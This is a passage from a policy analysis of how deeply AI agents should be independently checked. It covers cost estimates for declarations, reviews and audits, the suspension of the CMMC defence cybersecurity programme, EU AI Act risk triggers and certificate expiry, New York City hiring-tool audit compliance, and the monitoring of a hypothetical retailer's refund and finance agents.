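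The team also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that would work to government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The Board decides who may audit these companies, investigates complaints and sets fines. A similar body could run back-checks on AI assessors without changing who pays them. The Cyber AB's experience suggests that somebody would also need to check the new body's own files.

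### An accord that leaves independence undefined

On 29 September 2026, six large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord includes outside reviews but creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026).

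Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope and still keep its promise. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and accept outside reviews of their work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. The criticism is still correct, but disclosure and accreditation would leave the client hiring its own assessor.

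Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the signatories will hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they settle the standards. An auditor who has already signed a contract is in a poor position to object if the standards turn out to be vague.

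The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys proposals from Congress, the states, the executive branch and industry. The centre, a non-profit, expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal reviews. It also warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

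Given that warning, better incentives can improve AI assessments only so far. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure dust but had reasons not to report it, whereas an AI assessor with perfect incentives might still fail to find a trick that works on the refund agent.

### What the retailer's bank could do now

A bank could copy much of the Gujarat trial without a new law. It could keep a list of five qualified firms, pick one at random to examine the retailer's finance agent, and pay that firm a fee based on the work involved. The bank could recover the fee through the retailer's loan charges, because who can dismiss the assessor matters more than whose money pays for the work. For one client in five, the bank could send a second firm to repeat the main tests within a few days, and drop any firm that had missed an obvious fault.

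The retailer would have to agree, and it might move to a less demanding bank. The bank would also choose tests that protect its own money. It would want to test whether the finance agent can pay a fraudster, but it has little reason to test whether the refund agent turns away customers who are owed £80. A consumer group or regulator would have to ask for that test.

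## What each kind of checking costs and who can supply it

A bank that wants outside firms to examine the retailer's finance agent has to find them and pay them. The best official figures on both come from the American CMMC programme for defence contractors, because the government had to forecast how many outside checks it would need and what they would cost.

### The assessor's fee is the smaller part

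GAO reports that the defence department estimates an assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The lowest figure is presumably for a self-assessment against the 15 basic requirements, and the highest for an outside assessment against all 110.

A small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. About $31,000 of that goes to the assessor, and the other $71,000 or so pays for the company's own preparation, documents and staff time. A company that assessed itself honestly would have to do some of that work anyway, so hiring an outsider adds between $31,000 and $102,000 to its costs.

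Neither figure includes the cost of the controls themselves. The department assumed that contractors already had them, because its rules have required them since 2017. The US Small Business Administration (SBA) included them and estimated a total of up to about $594,000. If both estimates are right, the assessment accounts for about 17% of the total and the assessor's fee for about 5%. CSIS notes that some critics of CMMC confuse the cost of an outside assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standard. The retailer could make the same mistake by counting an engineer's work on a daily refund limit as a cost of assessment. The limit is a control, and the retailer needs it whether or not anybody checks it.

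Contractors can recover some of the money. A defence official quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) expected companies to "pass it on to the government" through their rates. But a company without a defence contract has to pay for the assessment before it can win one, which favours companies that already have contracts.

A refund agent has far fewer controls than a defence contractor's network, so these prices don't apply to it. Its costs can be roughly estimated by multiplying the number of days each check takes by a daily rate. The rates used here, £1,200 for an outside assessor or tester and £300 for an employee, are invented. At the outside assessor's rate, the 4 to 11 days that the certifier Schellman quotes for a first ISO/IEC 42001 assessment would cost £4,800 to £13,200, and each yearly visit would cost about a third as much.

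The table applies the same rates to the refund agent. The numbers of days and the first two elapsed times are guesses.

| | Self-declaration | Independent assessment | Technical audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside fee | None | £3,600 (3 days) | £8,400 (7 days) |
| Staff time, including the declaration | 2 days | 5 days | 9 days |
| Time from start to finish | A few days | A few weeks | 4 to 8 weeks, by Schellman's estimate for AIUC-1 |
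| What outsiders see | The signed statement | Settings, change logs, refund records and lists of who has access | All of that, plus the model's instructions, the agent's credentials and any trick that worked |
| Who can do it | An engineer who knows the payment tool | Somebody who can read payment records and question staff | Somebody who can attack an AI agent and understands payments |

Companies can easily overlook the risk of disclosure. A report that lists every trick that worked on the refund agent would be very useful to a fraudster, so the retailer might reasonably let the bank read the full report only at the retailer's offices.

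### How many assessors are enough?

By December 2025, CMMC had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead an assessment, according to GAO. Another 28 firms were partway through approval. Getting that far had taken more than five years, even though the scheme has a fixed, public list of requirements.

Whether 92 firms are too few depends on how many assessments are forecast. In its 2024 rule, the Department of Defense expected 135 outside assessments in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. If the 92 firms shared the work equally, each would do about seven in the second year and about 48, or nearly one a week, in the fourth. The fourth-year load looks achievable if more firms join.

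*Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that by July 2026 officials were emphasising a much larger number, roughly 100,000 or more contractors that would ultimately need an assessment. With a new assessment every three years, that is at least 33,000 a year, or about 360 per assessment firm, which no firm could do without growing enormously.

Customers can also inflate demand for assessments. CSIS found that large contractors increasingly require Level 2 from small suppliers that don't currently handle sensitive information, in case the contractors need to share some with them later. Banks could similarly inflate demand for AI assessors by requiring a technical audit from every customer that uses a chatbot.

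The department had not worked out what to do if there were too few assessors. Officials told GAO that they couldn't control such factors but could manage the risks by waiving the requirement. GAO objected that waivers would not solve the underlying problem. Waivers excuse companies from being checked without adding any assessors, and if officials granted too many, the programme would no longer verify much. The department's policy also ruled out waivers for some work by contractors with security clearances, so their subcontractors would have needed a certificate even if no assessor was free.

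Assessors also need retraining when a standard changes. The US standards agency published a new version of the security requirements in May 2024, but CMMC still used the old one in 2026. The bodies that run the training told GAO they could need up to a year to update courses and exams after a rule change. Anyone who trains people to test AI agents will face this problem more often.

The number of available assessors also limits AI audits. If all 633 CMMC assessors switched to testing AI agents and worked 200 days a year, spending seven days on each deployment, they could audit about 18,000 deployments a year, while the bank BNY alone has 20,000 employees building agents.

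### The suspension of July 2026

The second phase of CMMC was due to start on 10 November 2026. Many contractors that hold sensitive information would then have needed an outside assessment to compete for certain contracts. The assessor would have read policies and technical records, interviewed staff and tested selected controls.

On 13 July, the department suspended phase 2 of CMMC. The head of the SBA called the programme an "untenable barrier" for small firms. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. DefenseScoop reported that government research suggested the policy would drive many companies out of defence work. Ramish and Prince's *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies,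 wrote that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to add suppliers quickly.

The duty to protect the information stayed in force. The defence department, now called the Department of War, continues to rely on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments. But its programme managers cannot require an outside certificate in new contracts and must remove that requirement from current solicitations. Ramish and Prince, partners at a law firm, warn that companies may face a greater risk of liability for false claims during the suspension, because they must still affirm that they comply.

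Opponents of the suspension have a good case. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) argues that the government needs confidence in contractors' security, and that self-assessments are no substitute for independent checks. CSIS adds that stolen weapons data does the same damage whether a large or small company lost it.

The cost figures also weaken the official reasons for the suspension. A small company that already meets all 110 requirements saves at most about $102,000. A company that never built the controls could save far more if it uses the suspension to delay them further. Contractors' self-reported scores do not reliably show which companies lack the controls.

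The shortage of assessors is a better reason for delay. If officials really expected 100,000 companies to need certificates, 92 firms could not have assessed them all. The shortage was a reason to start with the contractors that hold the most sensitive information, but the department suspended the requirement for everybody.

### What the review found

By 9 September, the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, totalling over 10,000 pages. Davies said more than half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many respondents presumably stood to save money.

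Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a vendor's summary of news coverage, describes internal summaries of 997 responses. Respondents frequently mentioned software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also complained about the price of outside assessments. Most of these costs come from meeting the security requirements, which the department did not suspend.

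In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the review task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems lists more consistent guidance for assessors, clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security frameworks, new deadlines for fixing some gaps, and a move to the newer security standard. The task force also discussed restarting the second phase in a narrower form. As of 30 October, the department had not approved any of these options or set a new date.

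A narrower restart seems the best of these ideas. It would keep outside checks where a leak would do the most harm, and the existing assessors could probably handle the work. It may take a while, though. Summit 7, a company that sells services to contractors, predicts in *The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope* (2026) that new rules can't be ready before the 2028 election.

### Who pays when a rule is too strict or too light

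If a rule requires a deep check that few organisations can get, officials have to grant waivers, accept that some companies will leave, or postpone the rule. With CMMC, officials planned for waivers and feared that companies would leave, and they ended up delaying the rule. The delay also reduced the advantage of companies that had paid for an early assessment, which may make others slower to prepare next time.

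A light rule is cheaper to follow, but other people bear the losses when it fails. If a contractor's weak password lets a spy copy a design, most of the damage falls on the government. If the retailer's refund agent turns away customers who are owed £80, they lose the money.

One compromise is a temporary pass. Under the 2024 rule, a company that meets at least 80% of the requirements can receive a conditional status and win contracts, provided the missing requirements are on a permitted list. It then has 180 days to meet them and pass a second assessment. The permitted list matters more than the 80% threshold, because a temporary pass would suit a retailer with incomplete training records but would be reckless for one whose finance agent can pay anybody.

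### Cheaper checks that stay deep

An organisation can save money by testing fewer deployments thoroughly instead of testing them all badly. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers with refund agents, and a technical audit costs £10,500, including staff time but not the cost of the declaration. Auditing all of them would cost £10.5 million. If every customer signs a declaration and the bank audits 50 at random, the audits cost £525,000, an average of £525 across all 1,000 customers.

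Because the bank picks the 50 declarations at random, finding ten false ones would let it estimate that about 20% of all declarations are false, give or take 11 percentage points. Random selection also means every customer knows it might be checked next.

If 200 of the 1,000 declarations are false, the bank's sample would catch about ten and miss about 190. Missing that many may be tolerable for refunds with a daily limit, but not for agents that can lose £180,000 in one payment.

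Customers of the same vendor can also share an audit. If 1,000 retailers use the same payment tool and split the cost of one £40,000 audit, each pays £40. Each retailer would still need someone to check its own settings and credentials, but this might take two days instead of seven. The total would be about £3,040 per retailer instead of £10,500.

Two companies that serve defence contractors want something similar for CMMC. Summit 7 argues that assessors should issue a single certification to each firm that manages contractors' computers, and that the firm's clients should inherit the result. PreVeil proposes certifying cloud services centrally, with a government review twice a year. Providers would no longer have to send their full security files to thousands of customers, so sharing an audit would reduce disclosure as well as cost. Both companies would benefit from these changes, but the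 arithmetic supports them. As with a platform profile, though, a fault that the audit missed would affect everyone who relies on it.

Organisations can also reuse evidence. The retailer's bank, insurer and certifier might all ask for the log of changes to the refund limit. An assessor could watch an employee export it once, record the date, and let all three rely on the copy. The Cyber AB, which authorises CMMC's assessment firms, supports cutting duplicate documentation. But the retailer can reuse evidence only when the same thing is being checked. For example, an insurer's test of how much the agent could lose won't show whether the agent wrongly refuses refunds.

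Some evidence can be collected automatically. In a day or two, an engineer could write a script that reads the refund limit every night and alerts the finance director if it is no longer £50 per order. Davies wants CMMC to depend less on assessments at a single point in time, and a script like this would help. But it checks only the settings the engineer thought of. Someone independent should test the script by changing the limit on a copy of the system, and the people who can raise the real limit should not be able to switch the script off.

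### The retailer's yearly bill

The estimates below cover the retailer's three systems, again at £1,200 a day for outsiders and £300 for staff. Declarations take half a day for the drafting assistant, two days for the refund agent and three for the finance agent. Technical audits take three, seven and ten outside days respectively. Each day of outside work also takes a day of an employee's time.

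Under the scaled policy, the drafting assistant gets only a declaration, the refund agent has a daily limit and a three-day review of its records, and the finance agent gets a technical audit. If the finance agent can only prepare payments, as in the last row, a three-day review is enough for it too.

| Policy | Outside days | Outside fees | Staff cost | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All declared | 0 | £0 | £1,650 | £1,650 |
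| All audited | 20 | £24,000 | £7,650 | £31,650 |
| Scaled | 13 | £15,600 | £5,550 | £21,150 |
| Scaled, with a restricted finance agent | 6 | £7,200 | £3,450 | £10,650 |

Scaling alone saves the retailer only a third, because two of its three systems can move money. Restricting the finance agent halves the remaining bill. An employee would have to phone suppliers before changing their bank details, but 50 calls a year at 15 minutes each would cost about £500 in wages. Releasing payments by hand would take more time.

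The finance agent's audit costs £15,000, including staff time. If the loss it might prevent is £180,000, the audit pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by more than 8 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for an agent nobody has tested, but less so for one that passed last year and hasn't changed. The refund agent's review costs £4,500, more than the £4,000 the agent could lose in one night with a daily limit, so the retailer might skip it on money alone.

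Scaling saves much more when most systems are harmless. Suppose a company has 28 drafting assistants plus the same refund and finance agents. Auditing all 30 systems would cost £157,200 a year, while the scaled policy would cost £25,200.

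## What should trigger a deeper check, and when a result expires

Scaling checks to risk saves a company money only if somebody correctly identifies the few systems that can do serious harm. That person needs triggers, which are facts about a deployment that move it to a deeper check. The main candidates are what the system is for, whom it affects, what it can access and do, how much it does without approval, and how large the organisation is.

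### Purpose: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems mainly by purpose. A system is "high-risk" if it is part of the safety equipment of a product that needs outside assessment, or if its use appears on a list. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the list's areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The list covers ranking job applicants but not paying suppliers, so the high-risk rules would not apply to the retailer's most dangerous system even if the retailer used it in Dublin.

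The company that develops the system, called the provider, decides whether its product is high-risk, and national authorities supervise that decision. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's purpose is whatever the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider can't avoid the high-risk label by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its adverts show a recruiter using the product.

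The high-risk label usually doesn't trigger a check by an outside assessor. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who checks a system before it goes on sale. A "notified body" is an outside assessor that a government has approved for this work.

| High-risk system | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards. Otherwise a notified body |
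| Every other use on the list, including hiring | The provider, with no notified body |
| Products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A hiring tool therefore reaches the market on what amounts to a self-declaration. The label requires the provider to do much more work, such as on documentation and human oversight, but nobody independent has to check the tool first. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to other listed uses, but it must first consider how well providers' own checks have worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. That requirement is sensible given the American experience with defence contractors.

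There is no record of how well those checks work, because the rules have not started to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, and set 2 August 2028 for products. The lawmakers blamed delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. They also made clear that if the law on a product offers a choice of assessment, the manufacturer need not choose an outside one only because the product contains high-risk AI.

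Organisations that use high-risk systems, called deployers, have their own duties from the same dates. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists these duties, none of which includes an outside check. If the retailer buys a tool that ranks job applicants in Ireland, it must follow the provider's instructions, put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight, monitor the tool, and tell both applicants and its own workers about it. If it has reason to think the tool is dangerous, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months, so an assessor who arrives after eight months may find that the logs from the first two are gone.

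The purpose trigger does catch one change the others would miss. Suppose a manager starts pasting CVs into the drafting assistant and asking whom to interview. The assistant has no new tools or credentials, but if its vendor had ruled out use in hiring, the retailer has changed the system's purpose and takes on a provider's duties.

### People affected: Canada's impact levels

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, requires federal departments that want to automate decisions about people to complete a questionnaire. The score puts the system on one of four levels, based on how serious its effects on people are, how long they last and whether they are reversible.

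| Level | Effect on people | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | At least two experts, or publication of the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal |

The experts can come from another public body, a university, a non-profit or a contractor. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary, which makes the review harder to ignore. At Levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision.

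Canada thus links each level to a depth of checking, unlike the profile scheme for financial agents. But its questionnaire can lead to a lighter review because of safeguards that the review should examine. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards, the questionnaire reduces the impact score by 15%. A system with a raw score of 80% would then drop from Level IV to Level III and need one expert instead of two.

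### Cybersecurity products and American banks

The EU's *Cybersecurity Act* of 2019 most clearly links the depth of a check to risk. It provides for certificates for digital products and services at three levels, based on how likely an incident is in the intended use and how much damage it would do. At "basic", an assessor reviews at least the technical documentation, and only at this level may a scheme let manufacturers assess themselves. At "substantial", an outsider must check for publicly known vulnerabilities and test that the security functions work. At "high", the assessor must also try to break in as a skilled attacker would.

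These steps closely match declaration, review and technical audit. But certification is voluntary unless another law requires it, and the certificate covers a product, so it would not show how a customer had configured that product.

US banking agencies set the scope of their April 2026 guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, by type of technology. Hsu and colleagues report that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI and directs banks to their broader risk-management practices. A bank could apply it to a conventional statistical model that scores loan applications, but not to an agent that releases the loans. The agencies may have had good reasons to wait, since methods for validating a statistical model don't transfer easily to an agent. But the guidance doesn't specify how deeply a bank should check an agent, and it would be a mistake to read the exclusion as permission to check less.

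### Autonomy and size

Autonomy is an unreliable trigger for a deeper check, even though an unsupervised agent sounds more dangerous than a supervised one. An organisation can lower an agent's autonomy on paper by adding an approval button that staff press without reading. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the EU's draft guidelines, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so it can't be a reason to exempt them.

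Company size is the weakest trigger for a deeper check, because a company with five employees can give an agent the same access to a bank account as a company with 5,000. The reason to consider size is that small firms can't afford as much paperwork as large ones, and the 2026 EU amendments handle this reasonably well. They let small and medium-sized providers, and somewhat larger ones, use a simplified form for technical documentation and fit their quality management to their size. These providers must still keep the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires.

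### When two triggers disagree

Purpose and action can give opposite answers about the same system. The levels below are judgements, not the result of an official formula.

| System | By purpose | By access and action |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants | High, because hiring is on the EU list | Low, because it can only read and recommend |
| An agent that resets staff passwords and changes their permissions | Low, because routine IT support is not on the list | High, because it can give anybody access to anything |
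| The drafting assistant | Low | Low |

Suppose the hiring tool wrongly marks down everyone with a career break, and 300 of 2,000 applicants have had one. A recruiter who reads only the top 100 CVs may never see theirs. The recruiter can ignore the tool's recommendations, and in that sense they are "fully reversible", as Hsu and colleagues label them. But an applicant can't get a rejection reversed if nobody knows it was a mistake.

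An attacker who takes over the IT agent could grant themselves access to the finance agent and then change a supplier's bank details, even though the IT agent makes no decisions about anyone's career.

The best argument for using the higher of the two levels is that they measure different kinds of harm. The hiring tool can't move money, but it can still harm the applicants it rejects. An average would put both systems in the middle, which is wrong for each. The higher level is also harder to manipulate, because a company that wants a lighter check has to lower both scores.

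Each added trigger sends more systems to a deeper check. If each trigger flags 20% of systems, and the triggers are independent, two triggers flag 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Five flag 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, so the company would again be checking most of its systems deeply. Purpose and action are probably enough, if "purpose" includes the effect on people and "action" includes access to sensitive data.

The trigger should also determine what the assessor tests. An assessor should compare the hiring tool's rankings across groups of applicants, but try using the IT agent's credentials. Spending a week attacking the hiring tool's login page would be a deep check but a largely irrelevant one.

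### The organisation classifies itself

In the EU the provider usually decides whether its system is high-risk, and in Canada the department fills in the questionnaire. Each knows its own system best, but also has less work to do if it rates the risk as low. New York City's experience is the best evidence of what can happen as a result.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. But the rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its recruiters use a tool in one of these ways, and an employer that decides a score is just one consideration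 among several doesn't have to tell anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. Only 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice for applicants.

We can't calculate a rate of law-breaking from these figures, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. If 10% did, the 18 reports would represent about 46% of the employers that had to publish; if half did, about 9%. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether an employer is exempt or is ignoring the law.

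The published audits may also overrepresent tools with good results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 indicates possible discrimination. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using theirs or decided that the law did not apply.

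The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covered, and one company could account for more than one instance, but the size of the gap still suggests that the department's review was superficial.

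The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools in the period under audit. Few complaints were likely, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. In addition, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

The EU has a partial remedy for null compliance. A provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list is harmless, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document its reasons, which authorities can ask to see, and register the system in a public database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept both duties. A wrong exemption is therefore at least on record. This would not help with the finance agent, which was never on the list, so its provider has nothing to register.

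An organisation's own auditors, or its bank, could also check a random sample of the systems it has classed as harmless. If they check 30 and find no mistakes, the share of misclassified systems is probably below 10%, by the same calculation as for clean test runs. Access is easiest to check because an export of an agent's credentials shows what it can reach, whereas checking its purpose relies partly on what people say they use it for.

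### Changes that void a finding

A correct classification can be out of date within a day. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold.

Hsu and colleagues list changes that would ordinarily void a profile: a new operating domain, a more consequential class of action, the loss of a critical control, new access, new ways for agents to delegate work to each other, and a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour. They want a profile to distinguish these from changes that require only partial retesting and those that don't matter.

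For the refund agent, with its cap inside the payment tool, the list might look like this:

| Change | Effect on the finding | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Narrows it. The cap still holds, but results about the agent's conversations no longer count | Repeat the conversation tests |
| The agent gains a store-credit tool | Voids the claim about the total it can pay | Test the new tool and its limit |
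| An engineer gives the agent a broader credential | Voids the claim about what it can do | List its permissions again and repeat the direct request to the payment tool |
| Somebody raises the cap or removes the daily limit | Voids the claim about losses | Choose the depth of checking again |
| Somebody lowers the cap to £40 | None on the maximum loss, but more customers now wait for staff | Check that staff can keep up |
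| The agent gets a friendlier greeting | Probably none | Record it |

If the cap were only a sentence in the model's instructions, the first change would also void the finding about the cap, and even the new greeting would justify a few tests. A finding about a limit therefore lasts longer when the payment tool enforces that limit.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning are an exception if the provider described them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The retailer could borrow this idea. If an auditor tests the payment tool with caps of £30, £50 and £100, the retailer could move the cap within that range without a new audit, provided the report gives the possible loss at £100.

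Rules about change can also discourage improvements. The high-risk rules mostly don't apply to systems already on the market before the start date unless their design changes significantly. A provider that redesigns an old system to make it safer might therefore lose this exemption and have to meet all the high-risk rules.

### Expiry dates, reviews and monitoring

The simplest way to deal with change is an expiry date. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a notified body's certificate to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for uses on the high-risk list. The body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if it finds the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem in time.

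Four years is a long time for an AI deployment. Suppose changes that would void a finding happen at random, on average λ times a year, and the finding is valid for *T* years. The chance that it still holds after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging over the whole period gives the share of the time that readers rely on a finding that no longer holds:

1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

With two such changes a year, an invented but plausible number, the results are:

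| Finding expires after | Share of the time it is out of date |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% |
| 3 months | 21% |
| 1 year | 57% |
| 4 years | 88% |

Quarterly tests, such as those under AIUC-1, are therefore much better than yearly ones for a deployment that changes this often. Yearly checks may be fine for a company's management routines, which change more slowly.

Hsu and colleagues also suggest that a profile should lapse by default every few days or weeks unless somebody renews it with fresh information. This protects readers if a company forgets about a system, but managers could start renewing profiles without checking them.

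Reviewing a system after each change wastes less effort, because nobody retests a system that has stayed the same. But this approach again relies on self-classification, since somebody has to notice the change and decide that it matters. An engineer may think of a higher cap as a temporary setting, or the vendor may replace the model without telling its customers. Some findings also become outdated even though the system has not changed, for instance when fraudsters discover a new trick or staff grow careless about approvals.

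Continuous monitoring is meant to fill these gaps. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that periodic audits of documents can't keep up with agents that change quickly and may exist only briefly. They want AI assurance to follow cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists towards monitoring their controls constantly. In their framework, software breaks a broad claim into small ones, collects evidence for each from the running systems, and records a pass or a fail. It then combines the results for a system, an organisation or a whole sector. If the nightly check of the refund cap fails, the broader claim that the retailer controls its payments fails too.

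The team compared 13 existing frameworks and found that they relied on documents and lacked the automation needed for agents. It rated its own framework "posture-ready", but on a benchmark it designed itself. It also mapped Australian guidance on AI to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot. This shows the method can work in practice, but not that it prevents harm.

Monitoring can also miss weaknesses that nobody has tried to exploit. Software could check the cap every minute without detecting that a customer can talk the agent into a false approval. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues sensibly recommend combining periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after major changes and incidents, and automatic monitoring of settings and behaviour that change quickly.

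### The night the cap becomes £5,000

Suppose an engineer raises the refund agent's cap from £50 to £5,000 to clear a backlog. The signed declaration, the assessor's review and the technical audit were accurate before the change, but they no longer describe the agent correctly.

The change would not activate most of the triggers above. The largest possible refund is 100 times bigger, but the agent has the same purpose, customers and autonomy tier and still "moves funds", so no category has changed. The invalidation list covers the change only because the cap is a control and somebody has weakened it. Lists should therefore include numerical limits as well as categories.

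The retailer's potential loss depends on how quickly someone stops the agent. The payment tool can process 200 refunds an hour. Few orders cost £5,000, so suppose fraudsters request £500 on average and the agent pays every time. The retailer could then lose £100,000 an hour, compared with £10,000 under the old cap.

| How the retailer keeps its finding current | When the agent stops | Possible loss | With a daily limit of £2,000 |
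|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly expiry | When somebody notices the payments | £2.4 million a day | £2,000 a day |
| Review after changes, if the engineer reports this one at 9 am | 9 am | £1.1 million | £4,000 |
| A script that reads the cap at 2 am and sends the finance director an alert, which the director reads at 7 am | 7 am | £900,000 | £4,000 |
| The same script, if it also pauses the agent | 2 am | £400,000 | £4,000 |
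| A check every five minutes that pauses the agent | 10.05 pm | About £8,300 | £2,000 |

The £4,000 figures assume the daily limit resets at midnight. The alert alone saves little because the finance director is asleep. Pausing the agent works better, although customers with valid claims have to wait until staff arrive. The cheap daily limit saves more overnight than any of the monitoring, provided the engineer can't raise it on the same settings page. Requiring a second person to approve any increase in the limit could have prevented the whole problem.

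If the retailer wants to keep the £5,000 cap, it should leave the agent paused until someone has decided again how deep the check should be. A three-day review of records seemed enough when the agent could lose £4,000 in a night. That review would still be defensible if the daily limit stays at £2,000, but the agent could then never pay a £5,000 refund. If the retailer also raises the daily limit, the agent needs a technical audit first.

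Suppose instead that the engineer restores the £50 cap on Friday morning. The retailer doesn't need to repeat the whole audit, but somebody independent should read the current settings, place a £60 test order to confirm that the tool refuses it, and check every refund since 10 pm on Thursday. The finding about the cap can then apply again. But if the retailer had also declared that two people approve every change to the cap, that declaration was false on Thursday night, and restoring the cap doesn't correct it.
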